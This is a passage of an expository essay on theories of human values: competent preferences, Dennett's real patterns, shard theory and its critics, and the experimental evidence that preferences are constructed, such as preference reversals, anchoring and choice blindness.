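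One defender made this precise with six possible states of the world, *a* to *f*. One person ranks them *a*, *b*, *c*, with the rest far below, and another ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*, with the rest also far below. If we group *a*, *b* and *c* as *x* and the others as *y*, both people prefer *x*. The critic replied that if *a* is his own ideal world, *b* the present one and *c* the ideal world of a flatworm, he still prefers *x* but would be far from content to get *c*. The two people do agree on the abstract description, and that agreement can be worth having when the alternative is *y*. But they do not have the same values, because their whole disagreement is about how to rank the states within *x*.

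### Values that predict

Steiner's own proposal doesn't require "human values" to have a single correct referent. He calls a preference "competent" if modelling the person as an agent who has it is a simple way to predict their actions reliably in a wide range of contexts. Someone competently prefers two bananas to one if assuming so keeps giving the right predictions, even if they have never been given two. If their answer changes with the order of the arguments or the wording of the question, and the supposed preference explains nothing else about them, it is incompetent, even if they sincerely report having it. Steiner compares values to the ideal gas law, which is a useful regularity within certain limits but isn't fundamental.

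As a rough measure, he suggests subtracting the bits needed to state a model from the bits of prediction it provides. Suppose we watch Ruth in 200 situations where she could be honest, 100 with friends and 100 with forms, and that stating one preference takes 20 bits (an invented figure). If she is honest 90% of the time with friends and 10% of the time with forms, "Ruth values honesty" doesn't help predict her acts overall, since half of them are honest. Two local preferences save about 53 bits each, for a net saving of 66. If instead she is honest 80% of the time in both settings, one general preference saves a net 36 bits and two local ones only 16. By this measure, the dispute between the latent-variable view and the context-bound view is a matter of degree, and the answer may differ between values and between people.

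Steiner acknowledges that this account leaves some things open. He does not fully specify which models count as modelling someone as an agent. An agent model must also allow for human limits. Otherwise, the lack of a cure for cancer would imply that nobody wants one. A competent preference need not be important, since Ruth may be perfectly predictable about biscuits and confused about what she values most. Competent preferences can conflict, as a liking for bacon does with a wish to stay slim, so a complete list of them would not determine what Ruth should do.

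The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) defended a similar middle position about beliefs and desires. He holds that a pattern in some data is real if there is a more efficient way to describe the data than listing them point by point, whether or not anyone has found it. He illustrates this with pictures of the same black bars with varying amounts of random noise. When one dot in a hundred is wrong, "bars, with these exceptions" is a far shorter description than the full list of dots. When half are wrong, no bars are left to describe. Dennett thinks beliefs and desires are real in the way the bars are, because attributing them to people lets us predict their behavior with a tiny fraction of the computation needed to track their neurons.

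Wentworth and Lorell judge their squirgle by much the same standard, but they apply it to reward signals inside the brain, while Dennett and Steiner apply it to conduct that others can observe. The two approaches can give different answers. For the man who dislikes shopping for his sick friends but always does it, "he values his friends' welfare" describes his conduct well, whether or not it describes his reward signals.

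Dennett also accepts that two observers may find different patterns in the same data, one simple with many exceptions and the other detailed with few. Each may predict well enough to be useful, and he denies that any deeper fact must make one of them the true account of what the person believes or wants. Two psychologists, one with a short ranking of Ruth's priorities and the other with a long list of her habits, could therefore disagree about what she will do next month and both be describing something real. Each could also be right often enough to win money betting on what she does.

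## Shard theory: values as learned, context-triggered influences

A long list of Ruth's habits may predict her behavior well, but it does not explain how she acquired them. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, offers an explanation. Both work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. They model the brain as a system that learns from reward, as some AI systems do. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Pope for the podcast AXRP (2023), described the theory as focusing on similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime.

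Pope and Turner count as a value any influence on choice that past reward created and certain contexts trigger, even a fondness for one brand of chocolate. Steven Byrnes has complained that they write "values" where he would write "desires". Their definition makes values context-dependent by definition, so evidence can bear only on where the influences come from and whether anything unifies them.

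### Three assumptions about the brain

The first assumption is that the cortex, the outer part of the brain that does most of our perceiving and planning, starts out locally random. Genes determine its large-scale structure, such as which regions connect to which, but the fine wiring comes from learning. Byrnes, whose work influenced the theory, compares this to a neural network for recognising images. Its designers choose how the layers connect, but it cannot recognise anything until it is trained.

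The second assumption is that the brain learns by constantly predicting what it will perceive next and adjusting when it is wrong. *Shard Theory* (Udell, 2022), an early overview, gives the example of guessing what is at the edge of your vision before you look at it. In this way a baby builds a world model, an internal picture of what exists and how it behaves, without any reward.

The third assumption is that simple, genetically fixed circuits produce reward in response to crude events such as sugar touching the tongue. Reward strengthens whatever computations were running shortly before it, so they become more likely to run again in similar circumstances. Udell suggests the rule might be as crude as strengthening everything that ran in the last 30 seconds, except what was already running just before then. This would also strengthen irrelevant twitches, but they would not gain much influence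 because they rarely lead to more reward.

Byrnes's own account, which Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* summarises, similarly divides the brain into a subsystem that learns from experience and a mostly hardwired one that steers the learning with goals and reward signals. But he objects to the word "crude". He guesses that describing the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. Shard theory requires only this difference in size.

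### From reflex to plan

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who comes to value juice. He first grabs a juice pouch that happens to be in front of him and tastes sugar. Reward strengthens the computation that led him to grab it, roughly "if there is a pouch in front of me, reach for it". This is little more than a reflex, and it does nothing when no pouch is in sight.

Meanwhile, the baby learns by prediction alone that objects still exist when he cannot see them. One day he turns round to a pouch he remembers is behind him, and the juice strengthens the link between that belief and turning. A belief in his world model can now trigger the behaviour even when he cannot see the pouch. Later he learns to imagine a series of actions and where they would lead. When he follows plans he imagined ending in juice and gets juice, the thought "this one ends in juice" gains influence over which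 plan he adopts. He can then set off for the kitchen from a room where he has never had juice. The juice shard is the collection of influences that grew from these similar rewards, from the early reflex to the later weighing of plans.

The baby may also want to play with an adult, and he can't do both at once. Pope and Turner describe the active shards as "bidding" for plans. The juice shard acts in ways that have made juice plans more likely in the past, for example by bringing the pouch to mind at the right moment. "Bidding" is a metaphor, since a shard need not plan. The theory doesn't specify what form the bids take or how the brain combines them into one action.

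On this account, the baby steers towards juice rather than reward. Reward is an event that changes his brain, and he needs no concept of it. A thought about a pouch was active in his head just before the sugar arrived, so that thought gained influence. This would explain why people don't seek out brain electrodes, even when they know that one in the right place would give them intense pleasure. When researchers wired a lever to such electrodes in rats, the rats pressed it to exhaustion and ignored food. The rats had felt the stimulation, which strengthened lever-pressing, whereas the people have only read about it. The theory therefore predicts that someone who tried it would want more, as many heroin users do.

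The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller is unconvinced, because billions of people already spend hours a day on social media, television and games that stimulate their reward systems. He also asks why one person becomes addicted to fentanyl and another does not. Shard theory is compatible with the first observation, since these people have experienced the rewards. It can explain the second only by adding that people's reward circuits or surroundings differ, which is plausible but doesn't predict who will become addicted.

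### Predictions and later fits

Pope and Turner apply the theory to several familiar puzzles, including Peter Singer's observation that most people would ruin their clothes to save a child drowning in front of them but won't give the same amount to save a child far away. In their account, people's concern for others grew from rewards they received in other people's company. CHAI's summary gives the example of a friend's smile, which activates reward circuitry and so strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke. Seeing a child in danger therefore triggers more concern than reading a letter about one, as with Ruth, the burnt house and the charity appeal.

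Shard theory's explanation fits, but philosophers had been discussing the gap for decades, and Schwartz's distinction between benevolence and universalism also explains it. A sharper prediction would concern people with unusual histories. Someone who has run an overseas charity from a desk for years, rewarded by photographs and letters of thanks, should respond to a written appeal almost as strongly as to a child she can see. If she does not, that would be strong evidence against shard theory.

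Turner's second example is that he is more inclined to make plans with friends when he is already with them. He attributes this to the enjoyable times that rewarded such decisions in their company. But someone with a single, stable value of friendship would show the same pattern, because people in the room are easier to make plans with and harder to forget. Friends who have only ever met online offer a better test, because under shard theory the pull to make plans should be strongest when they are online together, even if they later meet in person.

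The third puzzle is obedience. Participants in Stanley Milgram's experiments gave what they took to be severe electric shocks because an experimenter told them to, and fewer did so when he gave his orders by telephone. Pope and Turner suggest that years of reward for complying with parents and teachers built an influence that the presence of an authority triggers. This explains the direction of the effect, but the participants also felt concern for the victim, and without an independent measure of each influence's strength, the theory could accommodate any rate of obedience.

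Pope and Turner anticipate the complaint that shards can explain anything. They invent the claim that people become timid near tall sunflowers, and argue that shard theory rules it out because hardly anyone has been rewarded for being timid around sunflowers. The theory therefore excludes some claims, but almost every theory of human behaviour would reject this one, so rejecting it counts little in shard theory's favour.

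AI systems should be more informative cases because their history of reward can be known in advance. Turner and colleagues studied a neural network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the layout. Turner counts this as evidence that real systems develop several goals that different situations trigger. The result does show that a single kind of reward can produce more than one aim. But the network is much simpler than a brain, and it never had to reconcile its two aims.

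### Genes and learned concepts

Miller's main objection to shard theory is that values are heritable. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a given population at a given time, that genetic differences account for. Twin studies estimate it by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. In an invented example, identical twins' scores on a scale of political values correlate at 0.45 and fraternal twins' scores at 0.25. Doubling the difference gives a heritability of 0.40. Researchers attribute the remaining 0.05 of the identical twins' correlation to the home they share, and the other 0.55 of the variance to separate experiences and measurement error. This does not mean that genes determine 40% of any one person's politics.

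Political values are about 40% heritable, and religiosity, moral intuitions and tastes in food are heritable too. A 2015 meta-analysis of 17,804 traits found that heritability averaged 49% and that the shared home typically had a negligible effect. Heritability often rises with age, and for intelligence it goes from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Miller argues that shard theory implies the opposite trend, because it holds that genes set up the reward circuits before birth and experience then takes over.

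Pope replied that he had never held a blank-slate view, and guessed roughly that genes explain about half the variance in any trait, including values. The theory is about how genes influence values, and it excludes only extreme genetic determinism. Turner compared values to mathematical ability, which is heritable although nobody thinks the genome contains mathematics. Genes might affect how fast certain brain regions learn, or how they are wired at the start. Byrnes thinks we should expect the rise in heritability with age. A child whose innate rewards dispose her towards authoritarian politics may never hear an authoritarian argument at home, but as an adult she will probably hear several, and they will appeal to her.

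These replies remove the contradiction, but the data still do not support the theory, because it predicts no particular level of heritability. The finding that the shared home matters little also remains awkward for the theory. If values grow out of histories of reward, one would expect children from the same home to be more alike than their genes explain. Siblings may well have different friends and find different things rewarding in the same house, which could explain the finding, but the theory did not predict it.

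Heritability alone favors neither view, because genes could affect a single ordering of priorities or dozens of unconnected likings separately. It would be more useful to know whether the same genetic variants influence a person's values in different contexts. The evidence Miller cites on this is mixed. Fussiness about food and reluctance to try new foods share genetic causes, but different genes influence liking for meat in men and in women.

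*Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (Turner, 2022) goes further and argues that genes could not encode most values directly even if evolution favoured it. Engineers who want an AI system to value trees can't write code in advance that rewards thoughts about trees, because although the system will probably learn a concept of a tree, nobody knows before training which of its internal connections will carry it. Turner argues that the genome faces the same obstacle with learned concepts such as death. Genes can build a detector for cute faces from nerve cells in the eye, because those cells end up in predictable places, but they can't build one that fires when someone thinks about their family, suspects a fraud or feels outranked.

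Turner doubts that everyone's concept of a person ends up in roughly the same place in the brain, where a genetic circuit could find it. He points out that people blind from birth develop very different functional areas, yet they care about other people. He put the chance that genes can access several interesting mental events of this kind at 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation, and then lowered it to 3%.

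Miller objected that the same argument would prove that genes cannot build a spine, but this is weak because a spine grows in a predictable place and no gene has to locate a concept to build it. A better objection is that genes could store a few compressed examples, such as rough images of trees, and connect a circuit to whichever cells later respond to all of them. A reviewer also pointed out that older brain circuits already produce bodily fear and the cortex learns to predict bodily signals, so the thought of an armed stranger becomes tied to fear without any gene having to find the concept. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that the genome gains access to abstract concepts in this way. The reviewer's mechanism seems compatible with the rest of shard theory, since the tie to fear is still learned. If it is widespread, though, people's learned values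 will be more alike than you would expect from their different histories.

### Learning from others and self-control

Shard theory mostly describes what people learn from their own rewards. But children imitate adults from infancy, and adults learn about most of what they plan for, such as a pension or a career, from other people rather than by chance. *Computational anatomy of human values*, which credits shard theory and Byrnes among its influences, proposes that people first learn concepts such as honesty from language, without reward, and that reward only later ties these concepts to behaviour. Ruth may have learned from stories that honest people are admirable before anyone rewarded her for candour. The proposal is openly speculative, and its author expects many of its details to be wrong. If the order is right, however, many of the things a person values come from what people in her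 culture talk about, and reward mainly determines which of them she acts on.

Critics have also said that the theory neglects deliberate control. Its account of triggers matches one part of the psychology of attention. In a 2016 experiment, colours that had earned participants money captured their attention immediately, and the effect was larger in people who released more dopamine, a chemical involved in reward. But Corbetta and Shulman proposed in 2002 that a separate brain network directs attention according to a person's goals. Someone on a diet can also see the juice and decide not to drink it.

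Pope and Turner can reply that a health shard outweighs the juice shard. That explanation is easy to give after the fact, but the developed juice shard, which acts through beliefs, shows how it could work. Suppose a doctor tells a man that he has diabetes, and he refuses juice that evening, though he has never been rewarded for refusing it. Shards that act through beliefs can use a new belief at once, so his long-standing concern for his health can apply to juice as soon as he learns that juice is bad for him.

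This reply makes the theory more plausible but less distinctive. The baby's first reflex depends on his surroundings, whereas the adult's concern for his health applies wherever he believes health is at stake, which is how psychologists define a value. On shard theory, a value should depend less on context the more it is triggered by beliefs. Ruth's concern for her friends may apply wherever she thinks a friend is involved, while her habits with the expense form may depend on having the form in front of her.

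Udell concedes that shard theory does not explain well why people get better with age at seeing which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes years later and without any fresh punishment. If crude reward circuits determine what gets strengthened, a better understanding should not improve the process. Perhaps people rehearse chosen memories and learn from them through predictive learning, but Udell regards this as underexplained and allows that such gaps might falsify the theory.

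### Old ideas and missing definitions

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, thinks most of the theory's claims are at least roughly true, but almost none of the true ones are new. He traces them to research that treats the brain as a predictor and to models that treat the mind as many agents. He considers the new claims, such as the one about the genome, somewhat confused. He also complains that the new vocabulary makes the older research harder to find.

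Shard theory's idea of bidding has a precedent in research on the lamprey, a parasitic fish. Different regions of its brain each control one behaviour, such as tracking prey or fleeing, and signal how urgent that behaviour is. A structure called the striatum holds all the regions back and releases the one with the strongest signal. This is some evidence that brains settle conflicts by bidding, but not that the competing influences come from reward, because the roles of the lamprey's regions seem to have evolved rather than been learned.

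The more serious problem is that shards have no exact definition. Nobody has a procedure that takes a complete description of a brain or a neural network and lists its shards. Pope and Turner group influences that similar rewards produced, but they do not specify how similar the rewards must be. We therefore cannot tell from the theory whether Ruth's honesty with her friends is the same shard as her honesty with clients, although the answer determines how general her honesty is. Steiner's method of weighing the length of a description against what it predicts would at least give an answer.

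*Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026) presents a formal model that shares some features with shard theory. It models the probability that a language model agent takes an action given a context and a set of active values, P(A | C, V). V is a list of ten numbers, one for each of ten values in Schwartz's theory, and the context determines how active each value is. The model's precision comes from using the same ten values in every context, which shard theory does not assume. The model is closer to Schwartz's theory than to shard theory, and it was not designed to test shard theory.

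### Whether shards could come to agree

According to shard theory, people acquire their aims rather than starting out with one fixed set that their conduct reveals. The theory allows that these acquired aims could come to work as one system. Udell describes shards as what a utility function, a consistent ranking of all possible outcomes, looks like in a mind too small to store the whole ranking. If a person's shards were perfectly coordinated, her behaviour would resemble the pursuit of a single blended goal. When they are badly coordinated, she might avoid bars for weeks and then binge as soon as a drink is in front of her.

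Udell describes someone who turns down the best law school that has accepted her. She would like the money, but she expects that life there would reward her selfish side until it dominated the rest. Her refusal would be hard to explain if she had one fixed set of aims and the money served them. It makes sense under shard theory because her other shards can still outweigh the selfish one.

In the example, her other concerns also act together to protect themselves, which is the kind of coordination a proponent of the latent-variable view would look for. That proponent could accept the whole account of reward and learning, as with Rigoli's Alexander, and still hold that an adult's values form one system. Critics say advocates of shard theory spend too little time on how a coherent agent could emerge from many shards. Turner has written about that question, but the theory gives no independent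 measure of how well a person's shards negotiate, so for now an observer can only judge this from the person's choices.

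## Constructed preferences: answers that change with the question

People's answers often change with the way an experimenter asks for them, which makes it harder to judge Ruth's aims from her choices. *The Construction of Preference* (1995), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, opens with a passage in which Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler compare three views of values to three baseball umpires. The first umpire says he calls pitches as he sees them. On the matching view, people have values as they have a body temperature, and report them as well as they can, perhaps with some bias. The second says he calls pitches as they are, and on his view people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. The third says that pitches "ain't nothing till I call them", and on his view people commonly construct a value when asked about it. Tversky and Thaler thought the evidence fitted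 the third view best, and Slovic agrees. The latent-variable view requires only the first, since it allows people to misreport their values.

Procedure invariance is the requirement that equivalent ways of asking yield the same ordering of options. Weight meets this requirement, since comparing two stones on a pan balance gives the same order as weighing each on a sliding scale. Economists who represent a person's preferences as the maximisation of one quantity, utility, have to assume that choosing between options and pricing each one also give the same order.

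### One bet chosen, the other priced higher

Suppose an experimenter offers Ruth two bets. The safe bet has a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot has a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average they pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. Ruth chooses the safe bet. An hour later the experimenter tells her that she owns a ticket for each bet and asks for the lowest price she would accept for each. She asks $3.90 for the safe bet and $6 for the long shot.

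These answers do not fit a single ordering. If Ruth's prices measure what the bets are worth to her, she is indifferent between the safe bet and $3.90, and between the long shot and $6. But she prefers the safe bet to the long shot, which would mean she prefers $3.90 to $6. Psychologists call this a preference reversal, and it could cost her money. The experimenter could sell her the long shot for $6, let her swap it for the safe bet she prefers, and buy that back for $3.90. Ruth would be $2.10 poorer without having played either bet, and the experimenter could repeat the trades.

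The two bets (though not Ruth's prices) come from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They predicted the reversal because their earlier work suggested that people choose between bets mostly by the chances of winning and losing, but price them mostly by the amounts of money. They tested this in three experiments. The table gives the share of choices of each bet that were followed by a higher price for the other bet, calculated from the published proportions.

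| Experiment | Chose safe bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, imaginary bets, selling prices | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students, imaginary bets, buying prices | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, real bets, selling prices | 56% | 11% |

The third experiment made carelessness an unlikely explanation for the reversals. Each student saw every pair of bets three times, and before the final, binding choice the experimenter reminded him of his earlier choices. A roulette wheel then generated an offer for each bet. If the offer was at least as high as the student's price, he sold the bet for that amount, and otherwise he played it. Under this rule, naming any price other than what the bet was worth to him could only hurt him. Six of the 14 students still reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five more did so sometimes.

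Indifference does not explain the reversals either. In the first experiment, students rated how strongly they preferred the bet they had chosen, from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"). Those who chose the safe bet averaged 3.06 when their prices agreed with the choice and 3.10 when they did not.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested whether random error could explain the results, in effect using a small latent-variable model. It assumes that each person truly prefers one of the two bets, and that their choice and their prices each misreport that preference at some fixed rate, independently of each other. If p is the probability that a person truly prefers the safe bet, p(1 − p) can be calculated from the frequencies of the four combinations of answers. That product cannot exceed 0.25, but the experiments gave values between about 0.27 and 0.32, so a single preference plus random error could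 not have produced these answers. The model does not allow for systematic error, though, such as a general tendency to ask too much for long shots.

After the third experiment, the researchers interviewed the 11 students who had reversed their preferences and tried to talk them out of it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing how they could lose money round after round, and two refused. One student said that he used "two different models" to evaluate a bet and to pick one, that they were sound enough for betting, and that he would not change them.

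### Attempts to make the effect disappear

In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1973), Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the work with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, using chips worth 25 cents each. In one pair of bets, the safer bet offered 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips, with a loss of 24 otherwise. The long shot offered 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips, with a loss of 5 otherwise. Both bets paid nine chips on average. The gamblers chose each bet about equally often, but 88% of them asked a higher price for the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet. For this pair, knowing which bet someone chose gave almost no information about which one they would price higher, which is difficult for the latent-variable view to explain.

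The economists Grether and Plott (1979) wrote in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* that their experiments were "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed 13 reasons why preference reversals might be an artefact or irrelevant to economics, including the possibility that people behave oddly when the experimenters are psychologists. They paid participants according to their answers, controlled for task order and earlier winnings, let participants say they were indifferent, tested whether participants were bargaining, and ran the sessions themselves. The reversals remained, and were if anything more frequent when real money was at stake, although later economists have questioned the measure behind that comparison.

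Other economists strengthened the incentives. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel raised the face value of the payoffs, and Reilly put the money on the desk in front of each participant and increased the possible losses. Reilly found a somewhat lower rate of reversals, but they remained common in both studies. Slovic reports that Chu and Chu, and Cox and Grether, then eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Collins and James (2015) say only that the second of these studies, *The preference reversal phenomenon* (Grether and Cox, 1996), reduced them. Either way, people can learn to give consistent answers when inconsistency loses them money. This doesn't show that they had consistent preferences beforehand, because a person who dislikes losing money will find some way to make her answers consistent.

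### Why choosing and pricing disagree

A reversal could arise in two ways. Ruth's preferences might run in a circle, or she might value a bet differently when pricing it than when choosing. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, in *The causes of preference reversal* (1990), separated the two by adding a sum of cash between a person's two prices, which for Ruth could be $5. If she prefers the long shot to $5, and $5 to the safe bet, her choices run in a circle, because she has already chosen the safe bet over the long shot. If she prefers $5 to either bet, her choices are consistent, but she overpriced the long shot at $6. If she prefers either bet to $5, she underpriced the safe bet.

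Reversals occurred at the usual rate of 40–50%. Only 10% of them involved circular preferences, and nearly two-thirds occurred because people priced the long shot higher than their choices implied. Most people who reversed therefore made choices that fit a single ranking but set prices that did not. This does not mean that the choices are their true preferences.

Slovic attributes much of this to scale compatibility, the tendency for an attribute to count for more when it resembles the scale people answer on. Prices and payoffs are both amounts of money, whereas a probability has to be converted. When Ruth prices the long shot, she starts from the $16 she could win and adjusts downwards for the poor odds, but not by enough. The safe bet needs almost no adjustment, so its price comes out about right. When she chooses between the bets, she has no such starting point and can compare their odds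 and payoffs directly.

Several results support the compatibility explanation. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's second experiment, the larger the loss on the long shot relative to the loss on the safe bet, the more people chose the safe bet (a correlation of 0.82 across 49 pairs), but the losses did not affect prices. The ratio of the two prizes correlated with how many people priced the long shot higher (0.55) but not with how many chose the safe bet (−0.03). When researchers offered prizes such as a week's cinema pass or dinner for two, which people cannot copy straight into a price, the reversal rate fell from 41% to 24%. The remaining reversals suggest that compatibility is not the only cause.

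Preferences can reverse between choosing and pricing even when no risk is involved. Tversky and colleagues offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. 74% chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher immediate cash value on the later one.

A related effect occurs with things that people more readily call values. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described two highway safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% of people picked the one that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. Their figures implied that only 4% would choose the programme that saved more lives. Slovic's explanation is that choosing encourages people to go by whatever matters most, which is also easy to justify, while filling in a figure forces them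 to make trade-offs. In another study, 41% of participants chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher cash value on the computer.

Schwartz's questionnaires try to measure something close to how much people care about lives or clean air relative to money. If the answer depends so much on whether people choose or match, a survey that uses only one method will produce consistent results that hide the problem.

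### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70. For each product, students said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, which is effectively random, and then stated the most they would pay. A chance device decided which answer would count, so either could lead to a real purchase.

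| Product | Average price, lowest fifth of numbers | Average price, highest fifth of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |

Each fifth contains only about 11 students, so the individual averages are imprecise, but the correlation between number and price was between 0.32 and 0.52 for every product. Students with high numbers offered more than twice as much for the average wine as students with low numbers offered for the rare one. Although the students had little idea how much to offer, more than 95% valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average wine.

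The researchers suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices for a purchase instead of a single figure. Someone's range might be $5 to $30 for the average wine and $10 to $50 for the rare one. If she is first asked whether she would pay $25 for the average wine, she could say yes or no. If she says yes, she remembers it and sees that the rare wine must be worth more than $25. Her later answers are orderly because she keeps them consistent with her first one. An economist who saw only the later answers could easily mistake them for the result of fixed preferences.

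Consistent choices are the most natural evidence for the latent-variable view. But a person who remembered all her past choices and never contradicted them would look exactly like someone with a fixed preference ordering, even if her first choice had been close to arbitrary.

Students might have been using the number as a hint about market prices, so the researchers also tested an experience with no market price. They played 132 people an unpleasant 30-second noise and asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the payment they would require to hear the noise for 10, 30 and 60 seconds. The 50-cent group asked for 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for 40, although both had just heard the noise. According to the researchers, experience with the noise did not reduce the effect. A later paper by the same group,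 *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, suggests that people may not reliably know even whether a familiar activity is pleasant or unpleasant.

Later studies have tended to find smaller effects. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the noise experiment and found a much weaker effect of the first price. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021), in *Anchoring in Economics*, pooled several dozen studies of this kind and found a moderate average effect. A smaller effect would mean that people's ranges of acceptable prices are narrower than the original results imply, leaving less room for an arbitrary number to change the price they name.

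### Defending an answer one did not give

A Swedish group led by Petter Johansson and Lars Hall has tested something closer to moral convictions than keyboard prices are. In their first experiments, in 2005, they showed people pairs of photographed faces, asked which face they found more attractive, and then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Most people did not notice the switch and explained why they had preferred the face they were given. The researchers call this choice blindness.

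*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) used a similar trick in a survey of 160 people. Participants rated how far they agreed with moral statements, some about general principles and others about current controversies. As they filled in the survey, a concealed strip of paper came off the page, reversing two of the statements. For example, a statement that an action may be permissible even if it might harm innocent people could become a statement that such an action is not permissible. The participant's rating did not move, so it now expressed the opposite opinion. The researchers then asked participants to read some of the statements aloud and explain their ratings.

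Sixty-nine percent of participants failed to notice at least one of the two reversals, and many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes before. Not noticing is weak evidence that someone had no view, because people skim forms and trust their own handwriting. The arguments are stronger evidence, because we would expect a participant who firmly believed that harming innocent people is sometimes permissible to stumble over the claim that it never is, especially when defending it aloud. But a person who sees good reasons on both sides of a hard question could also argue either way. Nearly a third of participants also caught both changes.

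### From a variable answer to an absent value

One can use these results to argue that people often have no value for a question to reveal. Applied to Ruth and the bets, the argument is:

1. If Ruth has a value that settles which bet is better, equivalent ways of asking will give the same answer, apart from random error.
2. Choosing between the bets and pricing them are equivalent ways of asking.
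3. Her answers differ by more than random error can explain.
4. So she has no value that settles which bet is better.

The experiments support the third premise well, at least for gambles. Some economists and philosophers dispute the second premise. Others reply that people discover stable preferences with practice, or that the context of a question carries information.

The inference from varying answers to the absence of a value depends on the first premise, which is too strong. When two thermometers give different readings for a patient, one may be reading high, but the patient still has a temperature. Likewise, pricing might be a biased way of measuring a preference that choosing measures well. To rule this out, one would have to show that no reasonable correction for bias makes the answers agree. The casino result makes a correction look difficult, since choices and price orders there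 were almost unrelated. But Tversky and colleagues found that most people's choices were consistent with one another, so a defender of the latent-variable view can treat choices as the more accurate measure. The defender then needs a reason to prefer choices beyond their consistency. In the case of the safety programmes, it isn't obvious whether the people who chose or the people who filled in a figure more accurately reported how much they care about lives.

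Even if the argument succeeds, its conclusion is narrow. Lichtenstein and Slovic matched the bets in each pair to be worth about the same on average, which makes the order easy to reverse. Nobody would expect Ruth to reverse if the safe bet paid $400. Slovic applies the constructed view to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as careers, homes and surgical treatments. He denies that people read such preferences off a "master list", which leaves open whether they have a shorter list for simpler cases.

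Like Walasek and Brown, the psychologist David Krantz, whom Slovic quotes, doubts that people have a universal scale of value. He suggests that a person's preferences may be only partially ordered. Ruth might firmly prefer the rare wine to the average one, and a friend's safety to either, but have no settled view of how many dollars the rare wine is worth. If a researcher asks her for a figure, she will give one, and it will look just like the preferences she already had.

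## Articulated values: answers that exist before the question

To tell Ruth's settled preferences from the figures she makes up on request, a researcher needs some idea of which questions people have already answered for themselves. In *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything There?* (1991), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff placed questions along a range. At one end, people have articulated values, meaning they have already worked out what they want and only need to report it. At the other end, they have only basic values, such as a concern for their health or for wild places, and must derive an answer from those. In between, they have partial perspectives, which are stable views that settle only part of a question.

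*Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2012) argues that people "cannot know what they want in all possible situations" and so must construct specific preferences from more basic values. Ruth can therefore give two conflicting answers by deriving them differently from the same concerns, which makes construction less damaging to the latent-variable view than it looked in the gambling experiments. But if her concerns are broad enough to permit both answers, an observer learns little about them from either.

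A question is closer to the articulated end if the person has faced it often and lived with the results, especially if she has had to give up one good thing to get another. The table gives four examples.

| Question | What the person can draw on |
|---|---|
| Tea or coffee with breakfast? | Years of drinking both |
| A heavy pushchair or a light one, for a parent who has owned a heavy one? | Experience of the trade-off, though not of the new models |
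| The same choice, for someone expecting a first child? | A wish for a safe and comfortable baby, but no idea whether weight helps |
| How much extra tax would you pay to protect a wetland you have never seen? | Concern for nature and for money, but no practice in exchanging one for the other |

The two pushchair buyers come from Hoeffler and Ariely's *Constructing Stable Preferences* (1999). The wetland question resembles real surveys, and Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Valuing Environmental Resources* lists studies that used such surveys to price wetlands, groundwater and forest wildlife. In *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions*, Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel asked members of the West German public about energy policy and found substantial conflict between the values people expressed informally and those that a formal procedure elicited. The participants reconciled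 the two during the sessions.

### Discovering a preference or making one

The economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). It holds that people have consistent preferences but may not know them at first, and discover them through practice, feedback and an incentive to think. If so, a novice's contradictory answers are mistakes, and only the answers she gives after gaining experience reveal what she wants.

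The markets that reduced preference reversals fit this hypothesis. So does John List's 2003 finding about the endowment effect, people's tendency to ask more for something they own than they would have paid for it. The effect can shrink in people who regularly consider both buying and selling such goods. Cason and Plott (2014) suggest in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition* that confusion about the task may also explain some odd answers. Few people have ever sold anything under the rules that experimenters use to elicit honest prices.

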